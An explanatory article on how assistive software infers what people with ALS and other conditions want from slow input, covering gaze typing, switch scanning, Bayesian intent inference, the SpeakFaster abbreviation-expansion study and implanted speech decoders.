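# Inferring what a person wants when every word costs them effort

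## What makes input costly, and the choice an assistant faces

Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) refers to tools and methods that supplement or replace speech for people who cannot rely on it, such as a printed letter board or a tablet that reads typed text aloud. AAC users may have cerebral palsy, a spinal cord injury, autism, a stroke or a degenerative disease, and many of them find composing a message slow and tiring. Software can do part of that work by predicting words, completing sentences or acting on a short request, but it has to infer what the person wants from very little evidence and will sometimes be wrong.

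The principal is the person such an assistant speaks or acts for. The intent is what the principal wants said or done. The assistant cannot observe the intent directly.

### The people and their channels

Much of the research concerns amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that attacks the nerves controlling movement. Over months or years, people with ALS lose the ability to walk, speak and breathe unaided, but they typically keep control of their eyes after other muscles have failed. Some eventually become totally paralysed and effectively "locked in", according to *Attention and P300-based BCI performance in people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*. A brainstem stroke can suddenly cause a similar condition, locked-in syndrome. Such paralysis does not necessarily affect thought. The two men who tested a gaze keyboard for *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication*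 (2023) had been diagnosed with ALS 17 and 11 years earlier. Neither could speak or use his limbs, but both had normal cognitive abilities.

Those two men communicate by gaze typing, selecting letters on a screen keyboard by looking at them. A camera estimates where the eyes are pointing, and a key registers once the gaze has rested on it for a set time. The person first has to calibrate the system by looking at a series of targets, so that the software can match eye positions to places on the screen.

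Switch access suits people who can make one reliable movement, such as pressing a button, blinking or puffing air into a tube. The software usually works by scanning. It highlights the rows of a keyboard in turn until the person activates the switch, then highlights the letters in that row until they activate it again. At one second per step, the fourth letter in the third row takes seven seconds to reach, and a person who misses it has to wait for another round.

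A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into text, speech or control commands. Some BCIs pick up signals through the scalp, and others need electrodes that a surgeon places on or in the brain. BCIs matter most to people whose eyes are also failing. *Stage-Based Communication Rehabilitation in Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)*, a review, describes a patient who used a BCI for seven years, at first alongside an eye tracker and eventually as the only remaining way to communicate.

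### Entry rates

Researchers compare these channels in words per minute, usually counting five characters as a word. *It's Complicated* (Frisch, Wade and colleagues, 2026) puts spoken conversation at over 150 words a minute and the slower text-based AAC at about 2. Gaze typing usually stays below 10. *SpeakFaster Observer* (Tomanek, Cave and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of 8.1 from more than 130 hours of one person's daily gaze typing, logged over about half a year. For several other channels, *Text Entry Rate Of Access Interfaces Used By People With Physical Impairments* (Koester and Arthanat) pools 39 studies of equipment that people could buy or download.

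Implanted speech BCIs are far quicker. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports that a man with ALS averaged 56 words a minute in everyday use of his implant at home. Laboratory tests have reached 62 and 78 words a minute, but with roughly a quarter of the words wrong, according to the comparison in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026).

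The last column below shows how long the request "please open the window", 22 characters, would take at each rate.

| Channel | Words per minute | Time for the request | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | over 150 | under 2 seconds | Frisch and colleagues |
| Implanted speech BCI, one man at home | 56 | 5 seconds | Card and colleagues |
| Physical keyboard, people with physical impairments | 12.5 | 21 seconds | Koester and Arthanat |
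| Gaze typing, one person in daily life | 8.1 | 33 seconds | Tomanek and colleagues |
| On-screen keyboard with a cursor | 4.2 | 1 minute | Koester and Arthanat |
| On-screen keyboard with switch scanning | 1.7 | 2 minutes 40 seconds | Koester and Arthanat |
| Earlier publicly available BCIs | 0.66 | 6 minutes 40 seconds | Koester and Arthanat |

The bottom row is based on four people and describes the BCIs available when the review appeared, so it is weak evidence about implants. Individual rates also vary widely around the averages. Koester Performance Research's *Text entry rate for people with physical disabilities* gathers individual results for 177 people. Their median was 5.6 words a minute, the most common rate was 1.5, and 17 of them managed less than 1. Researchers may have sought out people with the most severe impairments, which would lower these figures. *I, Robot?* (Weinberg,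 Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 2026) gives 12 to 18 words a minute as typical of AAC users. An assistant designed around that figure would badly underestimate the effort each letter takes someone who scans with a switch.

Word prediction, the oldest remedy, does not help dependably. In one study that Koester and Arthanat include, prediction made no difference to nine people using a single switch until the researchers reconfigured the keyboard. They then reached 2.7 words a minute with prediction and 1.5 without it. The gaze typist whom Tomanek and colleagues followed had an average keypress saving rate of −0.18, which means more key selections than characters in the finished text, although the rate varied enormously between utterances. Corrections and suggestions that turn out not to fit both use up selections.

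### Effort beyond the clock

The effort cost of an input, or of an answer to a question, is everything it demands of the principal: time, fatigue and lost turns in conversation. Fatigue is hard to quantify. Participants in *EyeO* (2023), a study of eye-tracker calibration, said that gaze typing can tire and overwhelm people with ALS who are new to it. They also described a dependence on others when tracking goes wrong. A carer may have to study the pattern of misses across the calibration targets to work out whether the device has shifted or daylight is interfering with the camera.

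Eye trackers and BCIs demand constant attention with few chances to rest, as Frisch and colleagues point out, and correcting errors can take up most of a person's time. Some switch systems need several activations for a single selection. The effort required also changes over time. Medication and tiredness alter what a person with ALS can do within a day, so a question that is easy to answer in the morning may be hard by evening. Over the longer course of the disease, head and eye trackers become "increasingly onerous", according to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*.

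Slow input also delays messages, and a late message can be worth much less than a prompt one, even when every word is right. Fulcher-Rood and Higginbotham (2019), in *Interacting With Persons Who Have ALS*, explain that speakers leave few gaps between turns and that listeners tend to take a silence as a sign that something is wrong. In their example, a group is discussing a book. Someone begins typing how much he liked it, but the others move on to a new topic, and by the time the device speaks his sentence, it no longer fits. Some listeners don't wait at all and turn to talk to somebody else.

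According to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, people with diseases that impair communication report more isolation and depression, and in advanced ALS, losing the ability to communicate often determines whether a person pursues or withdraws life-sustaining care.

### One word, three intents

Suppose a woman who types with her eyes enters "window" and stops. Typing the word took her about nine seconds at the rate Tomanek and colleagues measured. She may want the window opened, closed or repaired, and her assistant can message a carer or operate a motor on the frame.

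The assistant starts with a belief, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible intents. Before she types anything, that belief can draw on the time of day, the temperature and what she has asked for in the past. Bayes' rule describes how the belief should change when input arrives. In words, the belief after the input is proportional to the belief before it, multiplied by the probability of that input under each intent:

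P(intent | input) ∝ P(intent) × P(input | intent)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "proportional to". After multiplying, the assistant divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, the assistant gives opening the window a probability of 0.5 on a mild afternoon, closing it 0.3 and repairing it 0.2. It also needs to estimate how likely she would be to type just "window" in each case. Opening and closing are everyday requests that a carer could guess from the state of the room, so she might well stop at one word, and the assistant estimates 0.6 for both. A repair is unusual, and she would more probably add "broken" or "stuck", so it estimates 0.3.

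| Intent | Belief before | Probability of typing only "window" | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open it | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Close it | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Repair it | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The word makes it less likely that she wants a repair, because someone who did would probably have continued. The odds of opening to closing are still five to three, since the input was equally probable under both.

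The calculation can be no better than its inputs, and the list of intents is a particular weakness. The list might omit, for example, that she means a window on her computer screen or wants to tell a visitor about a bird outside. A missing intent has in effect a prior probability of zero, and zero multiplied by anything is zero, so further typing can't bring it back. A careful design reserves some probability for "something else".

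### Commit, ask or wait

The assistant assigns probabilities of 0.56, 0.33 and 0.11 to the three things she might mean. It can commit to its best guess, ask her to clarify, or wait for her to type more.

If the assistant opens the window, it will be right five times in nine and spare her further typing. The other four times it will have overreached, which means saying or doing something the principal did not mean or did not authorise, and she will have to correct it. Typing "no close it" takes about 16 seconds at her speed, whereas adding "open" or "close" to her original word would have taken 7 to 9. The same imbalance arises when the assistant only offers text. Weinberg and colleagues note that accepting a suggestion may be quick, while rejecting or editing one often takes disproportionate effort for people with limited physical input, so a tired person has a reason to let a poor sentence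 stand. An assistant that counts acceptances as successes would then mistake poor sentences for good ones. The harm also depends on the act. She can have an opened window shut again within a minute, but a call to a repair firm may cost money, and she cannot take back a sentence the device has already spoken aloud.

A clarifying question, meaning any request for further input before the assistant commits, protects against those errors, but the effort it requires from her depends heavily on its form. "What about the window?" makes her type the word she left out, so it saves her no effort and adds something to read. A list of "open", "close" and "repair" lets her answer with a single glance if it includes the right option.

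People who live with AAC users already do something similar. Fulcher-Rood and Higginbotham filmed J., a man with ALS who typed by hand on a speech device, as his wife offered him lunch. She put two containers of food on the table, opened them and named what was inside. Within 0.3 seconds of her finishing, he was tapping the ones he wanted. He didn't use the device, though it was within reach. This is one couple at one meal, in a study that deliberately chose successful exchanges, but it shows how little effort an answer can take when the options are in front of the person.

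Asking is still the wrong choice when the answer is hardly in doubt. If the room is stifling and the window is shut, a question about opening it is needless, because the answer is worth less to the principal than the effort of giving it. Many such questions would cancel out the effort the assistant saves her elsewhere, and each one also delays her turn.

Waiting, which is all a plain keyboard without prediction does, avoids both the wrong action and the interruption. A little more input can also make it much clearer what she wants. Suppose she adds a space and the letter "c", which probably begins "close" but could begin "cracked". If the chance of a "c" is 0.8 when she wants the window closed, 0.1 when she wants a repair and 0.02 when she wants it opened, applying Bayes' rule again to the probabilities in the table raises closing from 0.33 to about 0.92. The two extra selections take her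 around three seconds by gaze. At the average scanning rate they would take about 14 seconds, and a visitor may have changed the subject by then.

Waiting can also fail completely. She may have stopped because she considers "window" a finished request, in which case she and the assistant are each waiting for the other. Human partners seldom just wait. Fulcher-Rood and Higginbotham report that when someone spells on a letter board, the listener tends to fill in the rest of the word or phrase and say the result aloud, which keeps the exchange moving and shows the speaker what the listener has understood. The guess also serves as a question, because the speaker can object before the listener acts on it. Software can do the same by displaying its interpretation and pausing before it acts, but the pause has to be long enough for someone who answers with her eyes. How sure the assistant should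 be before it skips the pause depends on how bad a mistake would be and how much effort an answer would take, which a formal decision rule can weigh against each other.

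## Expanding a few gaze-typed letters into a sentence

In the window example, the assistant received a complete word and only had to work out what the woman meant by it. A gaze keyboard also has to infer which letters the user intends to type, because eyes move constantly and people mostly look at things without meaning to select them.

### From eye movements to letters

In *The Use of Eye Movements in Human-Computer Interaction Techniques*, Jacob (1991) used an eye tracker that shines infrared light at the eye and films the pupil's outline and the light's reflection from the cornea. The outline and reflection shift together when the head moves and separately when the eye turns, so software can work out the direction of gaze without a head clamp.

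A person's gaze moves across a screen in jumps, with rests between them, called fixations, that typically last 200 to 600 milliseconds (ms). During a fixation the eye still jitters, generally by less than a degree, and the person doesn't notice. Jacob's software looked for fixations rather than averaging the readings, which would have removed the jitter but also turned each sudden jump into a slow slide. It registered a fixation when the reported position had stayed within about half a degree for 100 ms, and ended it after 50 ms of readings more than a degree away. Blinks of up to 200 ms did not end a fixation. In a jumpy three-second recording, the software found about six fixations, which was much closer than the raw readings to what the user thought he had been doing.

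Some error remains in gaze tracking, partly because the measured point drifts from the true one after calibration. Majaranta, MacKenzie and colleagues put the practical accuracy at 1 to 1.5 centimetres on a screen at normal viewing distance (*Effects of Feedback and Dwell Time on Eye Typing Speed and Accuracy*, 2006). Keys therefore have to be large, which leaves less room for suggestions.

A fixation shows what the person is looking at, but not whether they want to select it. If every fixation counted as a choice, they could not look anywhere without triggering something. Jacob calls this the "Midas touch" problem and considers it impossible, in general, to tell looking from choosing.

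Most gaze keyboards handle the problem by selecting a key only after the user has looked at it for a set time, called the dwell time. The key lights up during the dwell, often with an animation of the time remaining, and a click or change of colour confirms the selection. A one-second dwell usually prevents accidental selections, but it limits typing to 60 characters, or 12 words, a minute, even if the eyes moved between keys instantly. In one experiment by Majaranta and colleagues, 13 able-bodied students typed about 7 words a minute with a 900 ms dwell. By the end they all thought the dwell was too long, and they reported that it tired their eyes.

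People can learn to type with much shorter dwell times. In *Fast Gaze Typing with an Adjustable Dwell Time* (Majaranta, Ahola and Špakov, 2009), novices set their own dwell time, and their average speed rose from 6.9 to 19.9 words a minute over ten sessions. *There Is More to Dwell Than Meets the Eye* (Mutasim, Bashar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average dwell in that experiment fell from 876 to 282 ms, while key selections per character, including corrections, rose from 1.09 to 1.18. The novices therefore spent part of the time they saved undoing unintended letters.

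Mutasim and colleagues also measured how long each part of a selection takes. Nine novices typed with a fixed 450 ms dwell for 15 minutes on each of eight days. By the last day, each selection took 0.80 seconds, made up of 0.17 leaving the previous key, 0.10 travelling to the next, 0.50 resting on it and 0.03 when the gaze slipped off. Because people are slow to leave a key, keyboards with short dwells often enter a letter twice. The researchers then designed a keyboard with a 300 ms dwell for most letters, 500 ms for an immediate repeat and 200 ms for up to three letters that a word predictor rated as likely. New users reached 18.3 words a minute with it, against 12.9 with the fixed dwell. This design requires less evidence from the eyes for a likely letter, but people can still type an unlikely one by looking at it a little longer.

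Suggestions bring back the Midas touch problem, because people read them with the same eyes they use to select them. The gaze-controlled media player in *Mind the Gaze* (2025) uses a dwell time of 1,000 ms for list items so that people can read a title without choosing it. Riou, Schwab and Berard (2025) point out in *Interactions par franchissement grâce a un système de suivi du regard* that a longer dwell time doesn't entirely remove the problem, because anyone who looks at an item for too long still selects it. They tried an alternative in which people select by moving their gaze across a trigger, so they can look elsewhere without selecting anything. Novices did about as well with crossing as with dwell, and people with experience of gaze control did better with crossing.

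### Predicting letters and words

A keyboard can reduce the number of selections by guessing what comes next. Gaines and Vertanen (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication*, distinguish word completion, which guesses the rest of a word the person has started, from word prediction, which guesses the words after it. Older keyboards use n-gram models, which estimate the next word from typically up to four preceding words. A large language model can use hundreds of earlier words, including what the other person in the conversation just said.

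Large language models are awkward at predicting single letters because most of them process text in tokens, chunks that range from one character to a whole word. After "yeste", the next letter is almost certainly "r", but when Gaines and Vertanen read the prediction directly from one model's next token, "r" had a probability of only 0.0047, because the model's training text had rarely broken the word off at that point. Removing the unfinished word and searching for continuations that began with the same five letters raised the probability to 0.9999. With this method, the best model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.2 equally likely letters, compared with 2.55 for an n-gram model built for AAC. The improvement matters most for interfaces that need several actions per letter, such as Dasher and Nomon. However, each prediction took roughly 90 ms instead of 0.1 ms.

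Predicting whole words can save far more. *Thrivaad* (2026), which presents a system that reads eye signs, reports that entering "Apple" took 42.7 seconds without word prediction and 18.3 seconds with it. One favourable word is weak evidence about conversation, because a prediction list helps only when it contains the right word and the person looks at it in time. Frisch and colleagues note that showing more predictions may reduce physical effort but increase the mental effort of searching through them. They call guesses of several words or a whole sentence "big swing" predictions. These save many actions when correct, but repairing a wrong one can take more actions than it would have saved.

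### SpeakFaster

Abbreviation expansion turns a short code, such as the first letter of each word, into a full sentence. AAC software has long offered a simple version, in which the person stores phrases and retrieves them with codes. A language model can also expand codes for sentences the person has never typed.

The belief rule from the window example applies here too, with sentences in place of intents:

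P(sentence | initials, context) ∝ P(sentence | context) × P(initials | sentence)

If the person always abbreviates perfectly, the last term is 1 for every sentence whose words start with those letters and 0 for every other sentence. The initials rule out nearly every sentence, and the context ranks the rest. But one mistyped initial gives the intended sentence a probability of zero unless the model allows for typing errors.

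An earlier system, PhraseWriter, expanded abbreviations with n-gram models, but its users typed more slowly than on an ordinary phone keyboard because they often had to delete and retype. Google built SpeakFaster to do better with a large language model. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues described it in a 2023 preprint, *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication for Users*, and in a 2024 journal version, *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*. They trained two versions of LaMDA, a Google model that is now several generations old, on about 1.8 million examples each from collections of English dialogue. One version expanded abbreviations and the other suggested replacements for single words.

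A person who wants to say "I saw him playing in the bedroom" starts by typing the first letter of each word, "ishpitb". After each letter, the system shows its five most likely sentences and speaks aloud the one the person selects. For short, predictable sentences, the initials are enough.

If the sentence isn't among the five, the person can spell out part of it. They select "Spell", pick the initial that stands for "bedroom" and start typing the word. The list updates with each letter, so "bedr" may be enough. They can do the same for other words and, in the worst case, spell out the whole sentence.

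When a suggestion is almost right, for instance with "backyard" in place of "bedroom", the person can select the wrong word and choose from alternatives with the same first letter. This suits only near misses, and if the alternatives do not include the right word, the person can type it in full.

Cai and colleagues first simulated an ideal user who never mistyped and always noticed the right option. They measured the keystroke saving rate, which is 1 minus the number of selections divided by the number of characters in the finished text. SpeakFaster reached 0.657 and Google's ordinary phone keyboard 0.482, or about 34 and 52 selections per 100 characters. (Cai and colleagues report 57% more actions saved in their abstract, but these two rates give 36%.) Initials alone were enough for about two-thirds of the dialogue turns when the model had the earlier conversation, and for about half as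 many without it. Savings levelled off at around five suggestions. The saving rate fell to 0.647 when the simulated user tried to repair suggestions that still had two wrong words instead of waiting until only one was left.

### Results for gaze typists and hand typists

The two gaze typists with ALS then tried the system. One took part in a lab study after about four hours of practice. In scripted dialogues, where he copied given sentences, he typed 6.54 words a minute with SpeakFaster and 4.05 with his usual gaze keyboard. In unscripted dialogues, his speeds were 6.38 and 4.37, but there were too few conversations for the difference to be statistically significant.

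The other man used SpeakFaster on six days and averaged 10.4 words a minute over 27 sentences. His baseline was 8.1 words a minute, the average Tomanek and colleagues had logged in his daily life. This comparison is weaker than the lab study because he typed the SpeakFaster sentences in test conversations with an experimenter, which may differ from conversations with relatives and carers in ways other than the keyboard.

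Both men saved a far smaller share of keystrokes with SpeakFaster than the simulated user did, at rates between 0.32 and 0.36. Cai and colleagues attribute the gap to typing errors and wrong selections, and the man in the lab sometimes overlooked the right word on the screen. The models also did worse on people's own sentences than on the test scripts. When the man in the lab used the word-replacement route, the suggestions contained the word he wanted 58% of the time in scripted dialogue and 21% in unscripted dialogue.

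Nineteen people who typed by hand on a tablet also saved many keystrokes with SpeakFaster but gained no speed overall. On average, they were 13% faster in scripted dialogues and 10% slower in unscripted ones. The breakdown of time per word explains why these results differ from those for gaze typing. Most of that breakdown appears in the journal version, while the saving for the gaze typist comes from the 2023 preprint.

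| Seconds per word | Gaze typist in the lab | Hand typists |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes on the usual keyboard | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| Keystroke time saved by SpeakFaster | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| Time added by SpeakFaster | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Net effect | 6.0 saved | 0.3 lost |

The added time is mainly spent reading and choosing suggestions, plus a short wait for the model. Each avoided keystroke saved the gaze typist so much time that this hardly mattered. The hand typists needed only about half a second per key, so the suggestions could save them little. Their net loss of 0.3 seconds is best read as breaking even, since the breakdown covers the scripted dialogues, in which their average speed rose slightly.

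Abbreviating also took effort. The hand typists paused about 50% longer between keystrokes in scripted dialogues and almost 90% longer in unscripted ones, where they had to think of a reply and reduce it to initials at the same time. Fast hand typists seem to avoid this kind of effort by ignoring suggestions. In the data used in *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing to Guide Intelligent Text Entry* (2026), the four fastest typists relied less on suggested words and rarely looked at the list.

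An assistant tested only on people who type quickly by hand could therefore look useless even if it would help a gaze typist considerably. People who scan with a switch may gain even more, because each keystroke takes them longer. Cai and colleagues expect this but did not test it, and switch users would also have to spend time scanning through the suggestions.

Cai and colleagues tested only two gaze typists, both experienced users who happened to be available. Newer systems are hard to compare with theirs. *Text Typing Using Blink-to-Alphabet Tree for Patients with Neuro-Locomotor Disabilities* (2025) combines typing by blinks with a language model that corrects the text. Its ten participants typed 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast as with three other methods, but they entered only four requests, such as "Hot" and "Curtain". The gaze keyboard in *Multimodal Appearance-based Gaze-Controlled Virtual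 Keyboard* (2025) can run on an ordinary webcam. Twenty able-bodied people averaged 12.6 letters (about 2.5 words) a minute with a dedicated eye tracker and 10.9 letters with the webcam. Weinberg and colleagues studied a highly personalised AI system through autoethnography, in which a researcher examines their own experience. This method can document one person's use closely, but not how typical that person is.

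### The time it takes to read a list of guesses

A candidate list is a multiple-choice question that offers the principal a few guesses, and SpeakFaster's timings show how long someone with ALS takes to answer one by gaze. The man in Cai and colleagues' lab study averaged 3.5 to 5 seconds between keystrokes, several times the 0.8 seconds of the trained novices in the dwell experiment. Choosing the right sentence from the list took him 12.7 seconds in scripted dialogue and 21.2 in unscripted dialogue, although the unscripted average is uncertain by nearly 20 seconds either way. Choosing a single replacement word took about 7 seconds in scripted dialogue and 5 in unscripted. The model responded in less than a second, so a faster computer would barely have helped.

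Suppose that each keystroke takes four seconds. Typing all 32 characters of "I saw him playing in the bedroom" then takes 128 seconds. With SpeakFaster, typing the seven initials takes 28 seconds and choosing from the list takes another 13, for a total of 41. If the sentence isn't in the list, the person selects "Spell", picks the word and types "bedr". Those six selections take 24 seconds and choosing from the new list takes another 13, bringing the total to 78 seconds. SpeakFaster therefore still saves time on a sentence of this length after one failed list.

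Expanding initials may not save time on a short reply. Typing "Not yet" in full takes 28 seconds, while typing its two initials and choosing from the list takes 21. Short options are quicker to read, so the actual saving is probably somewhat more than seven seconds, but it could still be lost if just one list doesn't include the intended reply.

These figures are idealised. At the man's average speeds in scripted dialogue, 32 characters took about 95 seconds on his usual keyboard, which also predicted words, and about 59 seconds with SpeakFaster.

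So reading a list of sentences took him as long as three to six keystrokes. The time also depended on what the list contained. If the woman who typed "window" is as slow as he was, three single words such as "open", "close" and "repair" would suit her better than three polite sentences with the same meanings. An assistant should also not make her read a new list when its guesses have hardly changed. SpeakFaster refreshed its suggestions after every letter, but the person could ignore them and keep typing until a match seemed likely.

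### What context adds

SpeakFaster used the conversation so far as context. Lacosse, Tano and McNamee (2026), in *Multi-System Cognitive Steering for Generative Communication*, tested whether other information, such as the objects in view or the speaker's mood, could improve the guesses. In their example, the code "h-w-t-g-o-a-p" could stand for "he wanted to go out and play" or "how we think governs our actual perception". The letters fit both sentences equally well, so a model can choose between them only by using what people tend to say and information about the situation.

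The researchers used two sets of sentences. For one, they had a language model invent scenes and things that someone might say in them. The other came from conversations in which people discussed photographs while acting out assigned personalities. The researchers shortened the sentences to initials and asked Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, for five expansions. They described the rules and the context in a prompt rather than training the model for the task, an approach that Cai and colleagues had thought might one day be enough. They added the context in layers, keeping the earlier layers each time.

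| Layer | Generated scenes | Human conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abbreviation only | Abbreviation, plus the previous turn for replies |
| 1 | Reason for speaking | Speaker's personality |
| 2 | Emotion, and how explicit the wording is | Other speaker's personality |
| 3 | The object in question and other objects nearby | Objects visible in the photograph |
| 4 | Description of the scene | Description of the scene |

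When the model had rich context, one of its five expansions was right for 88% of the generated sentences. For the opening lines of the human conversations, which had no earlier turn as context, one of the five was right 73% of the time when the model's input included the visible objects. That was about twice the rate with the abbreviation alone, and adding the objects was the only step that significantly improved the five-guess result there. Withholding the personalities, which the researchers treat as emotional context, lowered accuracy by 5 percentage points for opening lines and 9 for replies.

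The 88% is not comparable with the SpeakFaster results. Lacosse and colleagues gave ten common words, including "the", "to" and "and", in full. Under that rule their own example would read "h w to g o and p", which rules out the sentence about perception. They also counted an expansion as right if a second language model rated its meaning, sentiment and intent as equivalent, whereas Cai and colleagues required an exact match. Equivalent meaning is often good enough in conversation, but the person might have rejected some of the sentences the model accepted.

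The context in the generated scenes was also unusually good. The researchers generated each sentence from a reason for speaking, an emotion and a target object, then gave those same facts to the model that had to recover the sentence. A real assistant would have to estimate them and would sometimes be wrong. No AAC user took part, and the simulated abbreviations contained no typing errors or personal shorthand. The result shows how much a capable model can do with accurate context, but the researchers did not test how often an AAC user would find the right sentence on the screen.

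Gathering the context may require a microphone for the other person's speech and a camera for the room, and Frisch and colleagues leave open whether AAC users or the people around them would want that. Lacosse and colleagues suggest that the eye tracker itself could record which objects the person looks at and pass that information to the model. But people look at many things they don't want to talk about, so a glance at an object is weak evidence that the next sentence concerns it, just as a glance at a key is weak evidence that the person wants that letter.

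## Decoding words from brain signals

A person with a speech implant tries to speak, and software infers the words from the activity of brain cells that would normally move the lips, tongue and jaw. This is far quicker than typing with the eyes, but the software has to infer every word, including those the person would have spelled out when typing.

### From electrodes to a sentence

The most thoroughly documented system is the one Card and colleagues, a team led from the University of California, Davis, built for a man with ALS whom they call T15. In 2023, when he was 45, surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the strip of his brain that controls speech movements. Wires carry the signals through his skin to a rack of computers on a cart.

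Each electrode picks up the electrical activity of neurons near its tip. For every 20 milliseconds of recording, the software reduces that activity to two numbers per electrode: how often the voltage crossed a threshold, which indicates that nearby neurons fired, and how strong the signal was in the frequency range of that firing. The resulting 512 numbers across all electrodes are the neural features.

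A neural network converts the features into probabilities over the 39 speech sounds (phonemes) of American English, plus silence, and updates them every 80 milliseconds. It might, for instance, give "b" a probability of 0.5 and "p" 0.3, since the lips make both in almost the same way.

A language model then searches a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sequence that best fits both the sounds and the way people usually put words together. Words appear on the screen while T15 is still speaking. When he stops, the software rechecks the whole sentence and a large language model rescores the leading candidates, so words already on the screen can still change. With the newest decoder, this last step typically took 1.8 seconds, or about five seconds for sentences of 20 words or more. He can then have a synthesiser read the sentence aloud in a voice modelled on his own before ALS.

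The same process works for other movements. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, describes an implant that maps each letter of a keyboard onto a finger and a position (up, down or curled). The person attempts the finger movement, the software decodes a letter, and a predictive language model again determines the final text. One of the two participants reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong.

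### When the language model outweighs the signal

The belief rule from the window example describes this search too, with the recorded signal as the input:

P(sentence | signal) ∝ P(sentence) × P(signal | sentence)

The language model supplies the first term on the right, and the phoneme probabilities supply the second.

Suppose a man tries to say "I feel old", which differs from "I feel cold" by one sound, the "k". The recording is poor and fits "old" only twice as well as "cold", while the language model assigns "I feel cold" nine times the probability of "I feel old". Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 9 to 2 for "cold", or about 82%, so the device outputs "I feel cold" and someone brings him a blanket. If the recording had been clear enough to fit "old" 50 times as well, the odds would have been 50 to 9 for "old".

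The weaker the signal, the closer the output comes to whatever text is most probable under the language model. Even if the electrodes recorded only noise, the system could still print a well-formed sentence. Readers can often spot a gaze typist's slip by the misspelling it leaves, but a decoder restricted to dictionary words and likely phrases makes errors that are harder to notice because they contain no misspellings.

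These errors can be hard to spot in T15's sentences. He rated "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as only mostly correct, and a listener might at least question "killer whales". But he also marked "thank you and i will have this later" as having one wrong word, and a listener couldn't tell which from the sentence alone.

If a rare name isn't in the decoder's vocabulary, the decoder will print some other word, however clearly the person attempts the name. T15 can spell the name instead by switching to a mode where he attempts one letter at a time, or to an on-screen keyboard.

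### One man's use at home

Over about 22 months, T15 used the system on 444 days for more than 3,800 hours, producing 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. Previously, he had communicated at 6.3 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, or at 6.8 by speaking to people practised at interpreting his speech. A researcher had to be present until day 281 after the operation. After that, his carers connected the equipment, which took about 20 minutes a day, and he operated it himself. He kept a full-time job throughout, which required more than speech. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, where he appears as Casey, he calls the speech decoder "only half of the puzzle", because he also needed to control a computer mouse, which the same electrodes allowed him to do.

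Card and colleagues also report a word accuracy above 99%, but they measured it in separate sessions where the participant repeated sentences shown on a screen, not on those 183,060 sentences.

| Setting | Words per minute | Accuracy | Judged by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted sentences, attempted with voice | 30.6 | Over 99% of words | Comparison with the prompt |
| Prompted sentences, mouthed silently | 49.7 | 96.5% of words | Comparison with the prompt |
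| His own sentences at home | 56 | 53.3% of sentences fully correct at once | T15 himself |

For the prompted sentences, the researchers counted every inserted, missing or substituted word and divided the total by the number of words in the prompts. This measure treats all words alike, so losing "not" counts the same as losing "the".

At home there was no prompt to compare with, so only T15 knew what he had tried to say. After each sentence, he used his eyes or the cursor to rate it as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. The researchers had told him to be strict, even about the difference between "cat" and "cats". The reported 92% "at least mostly correct" combines the 53.3% of sentences that were right immediately, the 12.9% he corrected and the 26.1% he left as mostly correct. But he counted a sentence as "mostly correct" if at least roughly two-thirds of its words were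 right, so some sentences in the 92% had nearly a third of their words wrong.

Part of the gap between 99% and 53% arises because word errors accumulate over a sentence. His sentences averaged 10.7 words, and if each word has a 96.5% chance of being right, independently of the others, a sentence of that length has only a 68% chance of being entirely correct. By the same calculation, getting 53% of sentences entirely correct corresponds to getting about 94% of words right. This estimate is rough because errors cluster and sentence lengths vary, but it agrees with Card and colleagues' report that accuracy in free conversation was not consistently as high as in the tests and varied with his fatigue, his speed, sentence length and topic. Most of his home use also came before day 600, when they installed a more accurate decoder.

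He accepted more errors in return for less effort. The 23,566 sentences he corrected needed little work, and on average he changed 1.3 words out of 10.5. He let twice that number of imperfect sentences stand as "mostly correct", presumably because listeners could follow them or because fixing them was not worth the trouble. He also stopped using his voice and mouthed words silently, which he found less tiring. This raised his speed from about 30 words a minute to more than 50, although silent speech was harder to decode in the prompted tests.

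The system also retrains itself on sentences he has marked correct, so giving a wrong sentence the top rating would train the decoder to repeat the mistake. He knew this, which gave him a reason to rate honestly.

### Other participants, voice and pitch

T15 is no longer an isolated case. At Stanford, Pat Bennett, who had lost her speech to ALS, reached the laboratory rate of 62 words a minute mentioned earlier. This took four months of training sessions and was more than three times the previous record, according to Stanford Medicine (2023). In September 2026, the company Paradromics announced that the first person to receive its implant, a woman in Michigan with motor neuron disease, had answered open-ended questions and talked with her grandchildren by phone. Her device is fully implanted, so unlike T15 she has no connector protruding from her head.

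Decoding brain signals into text loses the speaker's tone of voice. The Straits Times' *Brain implants give ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026) reports that the Davis researchers have translated a 46-year-old man's brain signals directly into intelligible speech. It also reports that a 58-year-old trained singer who had gradually lost their voice to ALS was able to sing a musical scale. An AI-generated summary printed with the article gives the delay as 10 milliseconds and says a reanalysis raised the share of intelligible words to 94%.

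Ten milliseconds is shorter than a single speech sound, so a system with that delay cannot wait for the rest of the sentence before settling on a word. Its errors should therefore sound more like slurred speech than like wrong words spoken clearly, and a listener who hears a slurred word can ask for it again. But the speaker loses the chance to review a sentence before it is spoken, which T15 has when the text appears on a screen first.

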